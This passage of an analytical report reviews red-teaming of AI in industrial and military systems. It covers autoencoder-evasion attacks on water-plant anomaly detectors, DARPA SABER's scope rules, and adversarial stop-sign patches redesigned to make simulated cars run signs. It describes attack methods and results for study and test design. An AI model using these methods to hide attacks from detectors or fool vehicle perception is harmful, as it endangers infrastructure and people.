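The grid's check uses a fixed formula. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, ask whether the number of altered channels matters as much when the anomaly detector is a trained model. Their main target is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It trains only on readings from normal operation, so it reproduces those well and abnormal ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the average squared error exceeds the 99.5th percentile of the errors on its training data.

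The researchers used data from two water-distribution systems. BATADAL is a simulated network with 43 sensors, a year of normal data and 14 attacks. WADI is a real testbed in Singapore, from which they used 82 sensors, 14 days of normal data and 15 attacks over two days. These attacks had already disturbed the physical process. The experiment tested whether an attacker could hide the disturbance by altering the readings sent to the detector.

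They compared three attackers:

- The replay attacker substitutes readings from the same time of day a few days earlier.
- The white-box attacker knows the whole detector, including its threshold. It finds the reading that causes the largest error, tries other normal values for it, and repeats this until the total error is low enough or a limit on the number of attempts runs out.
- The black-box attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning. It records normal traffic, trains its own autoencoder, and passes the abnormal readings through it to make them look normal.

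The black-box attacker never queries the detector, because a query might set off the alarm, so "hidden-box" would be the more precise label here.

The measure is recall, the share of time steps under attack that the detector flags, so lower is better for the attacker. Without concealment, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, so the detector already missed 40% of the attack time on BATADAL and 32% on WADI.

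| System | Sensors altered | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL (0.60 without concealment) | 43 of 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| | 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| | 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| | 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| WADI (0.68 without concealment) | 82 of 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| | 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

On BATADAL, replaying old readings from all 43 sensors hid the attacks completely. Replaying them from only 25 made the attacks much easier to detect than with no concealment, because the old readings did not match the current ones from the other 18 sensors.

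Erba and colleagues conclude that replay performs badly when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors. Their BATADAL results support this, but their WADI results are mixed. Replaying 70 of WADI's 82 sensors, or 85%, still lowered the detector's recall to 0.55, and replaying 10 or fewer also lowered it a little. The 95% figure is a poor general rule, though partial replay clearly can make an attack easier to detect.

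The white-box attacker's knowledge of the model made up for limited access to sensors. On WADI, it needed only four sensors to cut recall to 0.12, close to the 0.07 it achieved with all 82. But the researchers chose the four that the unrestricted attacks had changed most often, while a real intruder would be limited to the sensors that the compromised device handles.

A more realistic version of the experiment gave the attacker access to the sensors connected to one programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs part of a plant. On WADI, the detector's recall was 0.12 under the white-box attack, 0.36 under the black-box attack and 0.64 under the replay attack. On BATADAL, all three attacks reduced it to about 0.35.

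In that version, the black-box attacker could alter only one controller's sensor readings but could still read the whole plant's traffic. When the researchers also let the attacker read only that controller's traffic, the detector's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39 on BATADAL and from 0.36 to 0.45 on WADI. The attacker lost some effectiveness but could still hide part of the attack.

The researchers also ran the attacks live on the WADI testbed. The detector caught four of five disturbances without concealment and none with it. The black-box method took about 5 milliseconds per set of readings, which was fast enough because readings arrived every 10 seconds. However, both attackers could alter every reading, and the researchers simulated the alteration instead of breaking into the network. The live test therefore provides little evidence about whether an intruder could gain that access.

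*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) notes that Erba's attackers rewrite sensor values. So do the attackers in a study of another water-treatment testbed, where hiding real attacks required altering an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors. The attack in the 2026 paper leaves the values alone and changes when the detector's network observations arrive. A threat model should therefore state what kind of alteration it permits, because a limit of four altered sensors doesn't settle whether the team may also delay data from the other eight.

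In *INVARLLM*, Abshari, Shi and colleagues (2024) use language models to extract physical relationships between sensors from a plant's documentation, and raise an alarm when the data violate those relationships. They assume that no attacker can compromise every device, because vulnerabilities usually differ from device to device, and they call this a common assumption in the field. It is reasonable if the attacker has to break into sensors one at a time, but it fails if the attacker takes over the central system that receives all the readings. Erba and colleagues justify their unrestricted attacker on the grounds that it has this central access. A red team should test this kind of detector against both attackers.

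### Granted and earned access

Granted access is what the owner gives the red team at the start, and earned access is what the red team must gain during the test. All the knowledge and access in the grid and water experiments was granted, because the researchers assumed the attacker already had it.

Research on driving systems mostly does the same. Of the 54 attacks in the 2022 *SoK* on autonomous driving, 36 (66.7%) were white-box, 13 (24.1%) gray-box and 5 (9.3%) black-box. White-box here means complete knowledge of the driving system, including sensor parameters as well as the AI. The gray-box attackers lacked model internals such as the weights, but some needed the model's confidence scores or detailed sensor parameters. The black-box attackers either prepared the attack on a model of their own or needed no knowledge of a model. The *SoK* describes the gray-box and black-box settings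 as harder but more practical, and all but one of those attacks came from the last two years it covered.

The main argument for granting access is that it lowers the cost of the test. A team that starts with the model file can spend its whole budget on the AI component and may find in days a weakness that would take an outsider months. Granting access also lets the test cover insiders and thieves, who may have such files. It is particularly useful for testing defences, since a defence can look strong simply because the attacker didn't know about it. The *SoK* found that only three of eight papers on driving defences included tests against attacks designed to get around those defences.

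Even with full knowledge, the team may miss the worst case. On BATADAL, the white-box attacker with control of all 43 sensors cut recall to 0.14, while simple replay cut it to zero. The white-box method had to search for a solution within a limited number of attempts, whereas replay needed no search. A white-box team should therefore also try attacks that need no knowledge. If it finds nothing, that shows only that its methods failed, not that the system is safe.

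The argument for earned access is that an assumption can hide most of the difficulty. The covert attack is a good example. If the attacker adds a false command μ to the controller's command u, the plant P produces P(u + μ). The attacker predicts the effect of μ with a model Π and subtracts that prediction from the reading. Leaving out noise, the controller sees

Pu + (P − Π)μ

With a perfect model, Π equals P and none of the false command's effect is visible to the controller. If the model underestimates the plant's response by 10%, a tenth of the effect remains visible, and the controller will start reacting to it.

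Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, simulate this attack on the fluoride dosing of a Malaysian water plant. They vary the quality of the attacker's model and find that both model errors and noise affect how well the attack stays hidden. But they assume that the attacker has already learned how the plant responds. In their model, a change in dosing takes 27 minutes to begin to affect the measured concentration, so learning the response by observation would probably take many hours at least. The defenders could notice the intruder during that time, and a test that gives the red team the model at the start leaves out this chance of detection.

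Real incidents give mixed evidence on whether attackers learn a system before disrupting it. Mattos and colleagues collected 30 cyber incidents at water facilities over 11 years and found none that contaminated the supply, largely because operators could switch to manual control. In one case, at South Staffordshire Water in England, the attackers stayed in the network for a long time before disrupting anything, which would fit an attempt to learn the system. In a reported attack on a Norwegian dam in 2025, however, the attackers had the access to change a setting but apparently didn't know how to hide the change. They tried to enter a value of 999%, which was easy to spot.

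The researchers think it more likely that investigators miss the learning phase than that attackers skip it. The incidents they describe don't show which is true. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption may have no reason to model the plant, and crude attacks are easier to discover and count.

Attackers who can read the right data can sometimes learn about the system with little effort. According to *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), which designs hidden attacks on water networks, an attacker can infer the necessary parameters from the control system's configuration and past operating data, or obtain the current estimates for the sensors under attack. Similarly, Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker on BATADAL reduced recall to 0.22 with only 5% of the normal data, about 18 days' worth, compared with 0.14 with the full year. An owner who lets the red team record network traffic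 for weeks is therefore also letting it learn how the system behaves.

One test can combine the two kinds of access. Suppose an off-road vehicle's red team gets two weeks to break into the onboard network from outside. If it fails, the owner provides a login, and the team attacks the image model. The test has two results: this team did not get in within two weeks, and a team with a login could slow the vehicle by 40%. If the report merged them, readers might think an outsider had slowed the vehicle, or that the vehicle was safe.

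If a test includes both a phase where the red team must earn its access and one where the owner grants it, the earned-access phase has to come first, because the team can't forget what the owner has told it. A test can also start the team with partial access, as DARPA's SABER programme distinguishes several levels of starting access.

### What the access would cost an attacker

When the owner grants the red team access, readers of the results still need to know how hard it would be for an attacker to get that access. One way to assess this comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's standard for the cybersecurity of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles (ISO/SAE, 2021). It rates the feasibility of an attack path, meaning the steps an attacker takes to reach a goal. The rating is high if the path takes little effort, medium or low if it takes more, and very low if it takes a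 very high effort (*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, 2023).

Of the standard's three ways to arrive at a rating, the attack-potential approach is the most useful for describing access. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a general security-evaluation standard, and considers five factors: elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the item under attack, window of opportunity, and equipment. Elapsed time includes both finding the vulnerability and carrying out the attack. According to product documentation from the software company No Magic, each factor gets a number, and the sum determines the rating.

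The factors might look like this for two attacks on an off-road vehicle's image model. The entries are illustrative, not official ratings.

| Factor | Patterned board beside the trail | Altered camera frames on the onboard network |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Weeks to design and test a pattern | Possibly months to find a way in and prepare the changes |
| Specialist expertise | Machine learning | Machine learning and vehicle networks |
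| Knowledge of the item | The model or a similar one | The same, plus the message formats |
| Window of opportunity | Time alone on the trail before the vehicle passes | Contact with the vehicle or a working remote connection |
| Equipment | A computer and a large printer | A computer and perhaps an adapter for the network |

The rating measures the effort an attack would take, not its probability. itemis' *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from another software vendor, explains that the standard rates effort because attackers choose the path that requires the least. A low rating for the network attack means little on its own, because a sensible attacker will use the board if it achieves the same effect with less effort.

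After a red-team test, the owner should rate the difficulty of the attack path as if the attacker had to obtain everything the team was given. If the owner supplied the model's parameters, the rating must include the time, skill and opportunity needed to steal or reconstruct them. Otherwise, if the team needed two days with a complete model file, the rating will wrongly imply that an attacker starting without the file would also need only two days. The rating is only an expert's estimate, but the team can check it by trying to get the same access itself. If the team copies the model from a captured vehicle in three days, an estimate of six months is wrong.

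The threat model should list what the attacker knows, reads and alters, as well as giving the rating. Two attackers could get the same total even though one controls four sensors and the other all 82, and the water experiments show how different their results can be. Adding the factors also hides which one makes the attack difficult. An attack that is hard because it takes months of work calls for a different defence from one that is hard because the vehicle is rarely unattended. The threat model should therefore keep the five individual entries. It should also record which of the standard's three approaches produced the rating, since they can give different ratings.

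Feasibility also changes over time. Once someone publishes an attack or sells a tool for it, later attackers need less time and expertise. The owner then has to rate the attack path again, even if the vehicle hasn't changed.

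## What may the red team attack in DARPA's SABER programme?

The red team in DARPA's SABER programme may use any access route into a military vehicle or drone, but it may directly affect only the AI components. SABER stands for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. DARPA wants to build a red team that can test military AI under field conditions and serve as a model for later teams.

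According to DARPA's *SABER* web page, researchers have tested attacks on AI mostly in simulations or well-controlled physical settings, and nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. In its March 2025 announcement, DARPA adds that earlier work often assumes full access to the model and perfect control over its input. It treats the published results as an upper bound on what attacks could achieve in the field. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, though a simple replay attack once outperformed the white-box attacker in the water experiments.

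The programme manager, the army officer Nathaniel Bastian, is mainly interested in how an adversary could combine different attacks. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he says that people know AI has weaknesses but haven't fully explored how such combinations could cause real harm. For example, an intruder might steal a model over the network and use it to design a board to place beside the trail.

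SABER looks for weaknesses in the systems it tests, but making those systems more robust is out of scope, according to DARPA's replies to bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The red team will share what it learns with the blue teams, which supply and operate the systems.

### The rule and its two wordings

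One bidder asked which degrees of access the red team could use. DARPA answered that all methods of access are in scope, but that it limits their effect to "direct impacts on the AI components of the system pipeline". In the announcement, DARPA expresses the limit differently: the team may not directly manipulate components downstream of the AI. It gives three examples:

- In scope: using cyber means to extract the model's weights, which are its learned parameters, so that another attack on the AI works better.
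- In scope: using cyber means to alter the weights or the sensor input, and thereby the steering.
- Out of scope: manipulating the steering of a ground vehicle directly, without attacking the AI.

Under this rule, an intruder on AlphaTruck's computer could change the camera frames but not the throttle commands. Extracting the weights changes nothing on the vehicle, so it counts as preparation.

The announcement and the answer to the bidder don't quite match. The announcement expressly includes altered sensor input, but the answer, read literally, would exclude tampering with a camera or the cable that carries its images, because neither is an AI component. The most sensible reading is that the team may act on the AI or on anything that feeds it data, as long as the harm passes through the AI.

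That reading is still hard to apply to parts that feed more than one component. Suppose a vehicle's satellite receiver supplies both a learned mapping model and a conventional speed controller. A forged signal would then reach the controller both directly and through the AI. Neither wording covers this case, so the people running the exercise would have to decide it based on the vehicle's wiring and software.

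### What counts as an AI attack

DARPA defines an *AI attack effect* as an impact on an AI-enabled system that lets the adversary manipulate the system's output and so degrade or deny its operation. An *AI attack vector* is a method of causing such an effect. DARPA's examples are changing the surroundings so that the AI makes errors, altering model weights through a cyberattack, and manipulating sensors through electronic warfare (directed energy such as radio waves). An *AI kill chain* is a sequence of steps that uses one or more vectors to cause the effect.

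The definition of an effect is too loose to enforce the rule on its own. Steering is an output of a driverless vehicle, so hijacking the steering manipulates the output of an AI-enabled system and degrades its operation. The separate ban on manipulating downstream components excludes this attack. When a bidder asked for a precise definition of the effect, DARPA only referred back to the announcement.

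The definition of a vector also combines the access route with the point of manipulation, which a threat model should keep separate. "Altering weights by cyber means" and "manipulating sensors by electronic warfare" each include both.

In its slides for a bidders' meeting on 12 March 2025, DARPA sorts attacks into a two-by-two grid according to their vector and their effect:

| | Cyber or electronic-warfare effect | AI attack effect |
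|---|---|---|
| **Cyber or electronic-warfare vector** | Traditional attacks: out of scope | Cyber or electronic-warfare attacks on AI-enabled systems: in scope |
| **AI vector** | AI-assisted cyber or electronic-warfare attacks: out of scope | AI-informed attacks on AI-enabled systems: in scope |

Only the grid's columns determine whether an attack is in scope. Using an AI tool to find a password and then shutting down the vehicle's motor controller is out of scope. An intruder who gets in with an ordinary stolen password is in scope if they alter the image model's weights. A printed pattern designed to fool the image model would presumably belong in the bottom right cell, although the grid has no row for physical attacks. "AI vector" also has a narrower meaning here than in the announcement's definitions, where it includes cyber and electronic-warfare methods.

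The red team's permitted targets depend on what counts as AI. DARPA defines AI broadly, as one or more algorithms that interpret data to inform a decision, but the programme focuses on discriminative models, which classify or estimate something from data, as an object detector does. Generative models, such as chatbots, are outside that focus. The untrained obstacle detection in Sato and colleagues' slow laser tests would meet the broad definition but probably fall outside the programme's focus.

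The slides don't make clear what the red team may attack. For the ground vehicle, DARPA lists localization, semantic classification, voxel mapping and world modelling as functions the red team should affect directly. Localization means working out the vehicle's position, and voxel mapping means dividing the surrounding space into small cubes and recording what is in each. Engineers can do both without a trained model.

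DARPA also appears to count the planners among the AI components, and it lists vehicle controls, speed, safety and navigation as things to affect indirectly. But the same slide describes the red team's task as degrading "AI-based perception", so it is unclear whether a team could alter the planner's own settings, as opposed to the maps it uses.

### Eight points of attack

DARPA marks eight points of attack on a diagram of an example system, a drone with several sensors and a model that identifies targets from the air. Sensor data enter a pipeline that stores and curates them. Engineers use the data to train, evaluate and package the model. Other software then sends the model to the drone, where an inference engine runs it. The points and actions in this table are DARPA's, and the last column applies terms from NIST's taxonomy to them.

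| Point | What the red team does | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes the surroundings to poison the training data | Poisoning |
| 2 | Manipulates the sensors directly | Evasion, or poisoning if the readings become training data |
| 3 | Corrupts the feed from the sensors to the data pipeline | Poisoning |
| 4 | Enters the database to poison the data | Poisoning |
| 5 | Manipulates the model directly to poison it | Poisoning, possibly with a backdoor |
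| 6 | Degrades the feed to the running model | Evasion or loss of availability |
| 7 | Probes the model to extract information or recreate training data | Model extraction or recovery of training data |
| 8 | Adds an adversarial patch or a backdoor trigger | Evasion or activation of a backdoor |

The diagram shows nothing beyond the inference engine, which is consistent with the ban on attacking downstream components. The coverage before that point is wide. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says that people have focused too much on the model and that an evaluator has to consider the whole development and deployment pipeline, including the surroundings, sensors and data links.

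Points 1 and 8 both involve the vehicle's surroundings but differ greatly in timing. A patch at point 8 acts when the camera captures it. At point 1, the team changes a scene that the owner's vehicles will record, and any effect appears only in the new model the owner trains on that recording.

DARPA plans to include a working retraining pipeline in the exercises so that the red team can attempt such attacks. DARPA gives the example of an intruder who poisons a data store so that the model performs worse in one type of environment but still does well on test ranges. An owner who approved the retrained model after trials on those ranges would miss the problem.

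A bidder asked DARPA to guarantee that the blue team would train on the poisoned data. DARPA declined, but said the programme would test poisoned pipelines. The lack of a guarantee is realistic, since an attacker can't force the owner to use a recording. If an attack failed, the red team would need the training records to tell whether the model resisted the poisoned data or was never trained on it.

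### Borderline attacks

In answer to bidders' questions, DARPA said that tampering with the model's execution environment, meaning the software and hardware that run it, would count as an AI attack effect. It also accepted attacks on host software, deployment pipelines and flaws in how the parts fit together, provided that they create AI attack effects. The red team can therefore attack without changing the model's weights or input, for example by taking processor time away from the model.

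That partly answers a question about AlphaTruck, where perception and planning share a graphics processor. Slowing the image model would probably be in scope. But if the same interference also made the planner miss its deadline, the team would have directly disturbed a downstream non-AI component too, if the planner counts as one. DARPA's answers don't cover an attack that does both.

Another of DARPA's answers is in some tension with this permissive one. A bidder asked why a software exploit against an AI-enhanced camera wouldn't be an ordinary cyber attack, and DARPA replied that the emphasis should be on exploiting AI-specific features or components. An attack that stops the program that runs the model seems to satisfy the formal rule, because it affects the AI. But it seems to miss much of the programme's purpose, because the same attack could stop any program.

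Whether the red team may attack a communication link depends on what the link is used for. DARPA allows attacks on software components and communication pathways within the tested systems if they create AI attack effects, so a team could interfere with the link that carries images to the model. DARPA has no interest in cyber attacks on the blue team's command-and-control nodes, the systems through which people direct the machines. A link that carries both images and human orders falls between these two cases. An attack confined to the images would fit the rule, but jamming the whole link would also cut off the orders.

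An attack can be in scope even if the AI makes no mistake. A bidder described an attack in which the AI's output stays correct but exposes a weakness in later code, and DARPA accepted this "as long as it results in an intended operational effect". Suppose the red team fills a clearing with hundreds of small posts. The object detector reports every post correctly, but the long list overloads the planner and the vehicle slows down. This attack would appear to be in scope.

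Another bidder proposed feeding the AI an input whose correct output would cause a cyber effect in a non-AI component. DARPA replied that it accepts cyber methods of producing an AI attack effect but doesn't care about creating cyber effects. A detector output that crashes the planner and stops the vehicle produces the operational effect DARPA wants, but one that only gives the team control of another computer does not.

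In both cases, the attacker manipulates the AI's input and relies on a weakness downstream, so a rule based only on where the manipulation occurs would treat them alike. DARPA distinguishes them by their outcome. A red team planning this kind of attack should therefore write down the intended operational effect beforehand, because it could otherwise easily relabel an accidental software crash as a success.

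### Electronic warfare beyond the AI

DARPA's announcement says the red team may need electronic warfare to corrupt sensor data or the feed to the model, or to "degrade base system functions". Corrupting what the model receives clearly fits the rule, but degrading base system functions is hard to reconcile with it. DARPA doesn't define these functions, which would ordinarily include things such as radio communication and power. Attacks on these for their own sake belong in the grid's out-of-scope column.

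The slides for the drone exercise suggest one way to reconcile the two. DARPA describes electronic warfare that hijacks or removes human control, followed by false sensor input that redirects the AI now flying the drone. On this reading, jamming the radio is a preparatory step that leaves the AI in charge. DARPA does not say it meant this, and jamming that makes the drone fail by cutting off its radio would still be a traditional attack.

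Some drone flights should therefore include jamming but no attack on the AI. If half of those flights fail, and half also fail when the red team adds false sensor data, the team can't attribute that failure rate to the false data.

### How much access the team starts with

DARPA says in the announcement that it will not give the red team access in advance, including database credentials, backdoors already installed on sensors, and model weights. When a bidder asked whether the team could simply plant corrupted training images, DARPA replied that the team must gain access alongside the attack on the AI. In the terms used earlier, this is earned access.

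But DARPA also told bidders that the exercises would include white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access, and that it would provide different amounts of information about the tested system to see what difference the level of access makes. For the white-box trials, the team has to either receive the model's weights or steal them.

Both statements could be true in at least three ways. The team might start every attack without access and count as white-box only once it has stolen the weights. DARPA might treat the ban as the normal case but grant access in separate trials. Or it might release information in stages, after the team has tried without it. The first explanation is probably incomplete, given the promise to provide different amounts of information, but the published answers don't show which of the other two is right.

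The red team may not access the systems in advance, but DARPA promised general information about each one so that the team could prepare, and said that the government might provide a surrogate, a stand-in system for practice. During the exercises, the red team may learn from its own attempts but may not exchange information with the blue team. Even in a hidden-box attack, the red team will therefore know roughly what it is attacking, and by the end of a series of exercises it will have months of experience with the system.

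The low-access trials should come first, as in any test that mixes earned and granted access. If they came later, DARPA would need different people for them or a retrained model, which may still share many weaknesses with the old one. The four labels also need definitions, which the announcement's table of terms does not provide.

A bidder asked whether the blue team would actively protect its systems, which would make subtle attacks more valuable. DARPA said only that it would experiment with stealthiness in each series. A patch that works when nobody is looking for it may fail once an operator notices a strange board beside the trail, so a report of the result should include what the blue team knew and could do.

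### What the exercises measure

The rule limits where the red team may manipulate the system, but DARPA measures the effect on the whole system's performance, not just on the AI under attack. In the ground exercises, the main measure is the vehicle's average autonomous speed on the way to a goal. For the drones, it is how often they complete a mission, such as reconnaissance or a strike. DARPA also told a bidder that the red team's effectiveness would depend partly on degrading the decisions of a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises the machine.

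DARPA chose two quite different machines so that methods that work on both might also work on new systems. The table combines information from the slides and the announcement.

| | Ground series | Drone series |
|---|---|---|
| Red team's aim | Reduce average autonomous speed | Increase the rate of failed missions |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar, radar, vegetation sensing | Optical camera, possibly thermal |
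| Light | Ambient light and the vehicle's own | Ambient light only |
| Movement | Constrained, in two dimensions | Unconstrained, in three dimensions |
| Delivery of the attack | Along predictable paths | From any direction of approach |
| Planned location | Seattle area | West Point, New York |

A ground vehicle's predictable path makes it easier to decide where to put a patterned board, but its many sensors make it harder to fool. When a bidder asked whether the red team had to defeat all of them, DARPA said the team would need to consider effects on multiple sensors. The drone has fewer sensors that could contradict a false image, but the team may not know from which side the drone will view the target.

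Average speed is convenient to measure but does not reveal every attack. If the red team stops the image model from detecting a rock, the vehicle may keep its speed until it hits the rock, or pass it by luck and finish quickly. DARPA lists vehicle safety among the indirect effects on the ground vehicle, so a collision count would be an obvious second measure.

Meanwhile, the blue team has the opposite goal, which DARPA describes as raising the vehicle's speed in increasingly difficult terrain. Harder terrain would slow the vehicle even without an attack, and better driving software would speed it up. The effectiveness formula compares performance with and without an attack, and also includes the attack's time and cost. The comparison will be fair only if both runs use the same terrain and software.

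The bidder who asked about multiple sensors assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme. DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected this. The assumption is plausible because RACER was finishing as SABER began, and the planned location is in the same city as the University of Washington, whose research led to one of RACER's spin-off companies. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) reports that RACER's software drives without satellite positioning or prepared route maps. If SABER uses that software, forging satellite signals would probably do little to slow the vehicle, even though satellite positioning is listed among the likely sensors.

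### Who attacks, and when

Contractors develop the attack tools and combine them into a common toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university-affiliated research centres, then uses the tools against the blue teams' systems. DARPA also has this team design, run and evaluate the exercises. This is practical because the same people know both the attacks and the machines, but they would be judging their own work. An outside check on the speed records and on which attacks counted as in scope would make the results more convincing.

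The programme lasts 24 months. The first four are for preparation, months 5 to 13 for the ground series, months 14 to 22 for the drone series, and the last two for final reports and documentation. Each series has four experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months, and each experiment lasts about a week. In the first experiment, the team may use only existing tools, which gives DARPA a baseline for judging the contractors' new tools.

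DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the known contracts began later. DARPA's award notices show that it awarded two contracts on 1 February 2026, one to Lockheed Martin for $4,699,075 and one to BAE Systems for $3,888,370. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), a page on the BAE contract, gives an end date of 31 January 2028 and lists 51 bids. On 4 May 2026, Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. Kitware will lead the development of physical attacks and take part in field tests, with Scientific Systems Company as a partner.

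DARPA told SABER bidders that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities, not in defence. Some descriptions of these contracts still make SABER sound like a defence project. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) is one example, and Kitware also describes techniques to protect against attacks. The findings may well help people build defences later.

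If February 2026 was month one, the ground series should run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone series from March to November 2027. Three of the four ground experiments would then have been due by the end of November 2026. These dates are estimates because DARPA has not published a calendar.

The detailed rules may also have changed since March 2025, the date of the announcement's original text and the answers to bidders. DARPA updated the announcement twice in April, and the exercise planners may have since settled some of the borderline cases in non-public documents.

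As of early December 2026, no results from the exercises are public. This is weak evidence about how the exercises are going, because participants need at least a SECRET security clearance and contractors must get DARPA's approval before they publish anything about the work.

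## Does fooling the AI component change what the machine does?

Fooling the AI component sometimes changes what the machine does, but the component's error rate is a poor guide to the size of that change. This matters for DARPA's SABER programme, where the red team is allowed to manipulate only the AI but must slow a vehicle or make a drone fail its mission.

Researchers working on autonomous driving used to test this link only rarely. The 2022 *SoK* on autonomous driving reviewed the evaluations of 63 attacks and defences. Of these, 90.5% were tested for their effect on the AI component and 25.4% for their effect on the whole driving system, with some tested for both. For camera-based object detection, the most popular target, only 7.4% were tested at the system level. System-level testing was much more common in other fields, with earlier reviews finding it for 100% of attacks on drones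 and 94% of attacks on speech recognition.

Most researchers counted the frames in which an object detector went wrong and did not test how a car would react, largely for practical reasons. A self-driving research vehicle cost about $250,000 at the time, needed a test site, and could hurt someone if an attack worked. Simulators are cheaper and safer, but adapting one to a particular attack takes a lot of engineering.

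### Why the car still stopped

The reviewers ran three published attacks that hide stop signs in a simulated driving system, under 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. All three did well against the object detector. The best, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. But ShapeShifter made the car run the sign only at 10 mph (16 km/h), and the other two attacks never made the car run it.

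Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) used printed signs to study this problem in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They tested five combinations of three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and four object detectors. They filmed the signs outdoors from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector missed them in nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they then randomly deleted correct detections at the same rates. An object tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard controllers handled the rest of the driving.

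The attacks' success rates against the detectors ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but no attack made the car run the stop sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

The object tracker explains most of this. It links detections from one frame to the next, so it keeps following an object that the detector briefly misses. A typical tracker starts following an object after a few consecutive detections and drops it only after several consecutive misses. Apollo's settings are four detections and six misses.

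The attack also has a deadline. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. At 30 mph and 6 m/s², that is 15 metres. If the tracker still has the sign at that distance, the car can stop in time, even if the attack hides the sign perfectly from then on. SIB's sign was still visible to one detector in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If misses were independent, the chance of any six frames in a row all being misses would be 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million. Misses in neighbouring frames are not really independent, but the attack was clearly far from making the tracker drop the sign.

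The highest component-level figure also looks less impressive next to the results for an ordinary sign. It comes from RP2 against YOLO v2, an old detector that couldn't see distant stop signs even without an attack. These miss rates come from the published detection rates:

| Distance | Ordinary sign missed | Attacked sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
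| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–45 m (five ranges) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% |

An unaltered stop sign would have scored 66.4% on the same measure. Beyond 10 metres, the printed pattern made the sign no harder to detect. The tracker had little to correct in this case, because the attack barely fooled the detector at the distances where the car decides to brake. A component-level success rate is hard to interpret without the miss rate for an unaltered object.

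### Designing the attack for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned RP2 and FTE with the car's behaviour in mind. The original designers had given equal weight to every size at which the sign might appear in the image. But a sign of width L at distance D appears with a width of

s = Lf / D

where f is the camera's focal length. A car approaching at constant speed therefore records far more frames with a small sign than with a large one: the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². The redesign used this distribution. It also concentrated on the critical range, between the distance at which the detector can first find the sign and the braking distance.

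The table shows the results. The original attacks caused no violations in any of these cases.

| Attack and detector | Missed in critical range, original | Missed in critical range, redesigned | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

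On average, violations rose by about 70 percentage points. The 10% figure needed a further adjustment to the pattern. Each half of the redesign had a much smaller effect alone, with the realistic size distribution raising violations by about 20 points and the focus on the critical range by about 28.

The dashes mark combinations that the researchers left out because the car did not always stop for an ordinary sign. These exclusions are hard to reconcile with their first set of results, which shows no violations at any speed without an attack. They are plausible, though, because YOLO v2 never detected an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, and a car at 35 mph needs about that distance to stop. The claim that the original attacks had no effect is therefore doubtful for YOLO v2 at the highest speed.

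The result also depends on the car's tracker settings and how hard it brakes. When the researchers varied these at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average. With the tracker settings of the Autoware.AI driving system and gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in half of the runs. Gentler braking increases the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 metres, so the car must recognize the sign from further away, where this attack works better.

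Stop signs may also be an unusually hard target. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs in its original form and about 82% after a redesign. At 35 mph, the original pattern led to collisions in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector. At 25 mph, it led to collisions in 20% of runs with YOLO v2, which the researchers describe as more fragile than the others, and in none with YOLO v3 or YOLO v5. The stop-sign results therefore don't show that trackers generally protect cars from attacks on their object detectors.

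*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign results as a central reason for testing attacks in a closed loop on real hardware. A red team that tests this way should record the tracker settings and braking distance with its results, since an attack that fails on one car could succeed on another with the same object detector.

### Four cars from the showroom

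Commercial cars may differ from research software in ways that outsiders can't see. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested RP2, SIB and FTE on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. This is the 2025 NDSS conference paper that found "spatial memorization". The researchers had no access to the cars' AI models, so they prepared each pattern on one of two public object detectors and hoped it would also fool the car.

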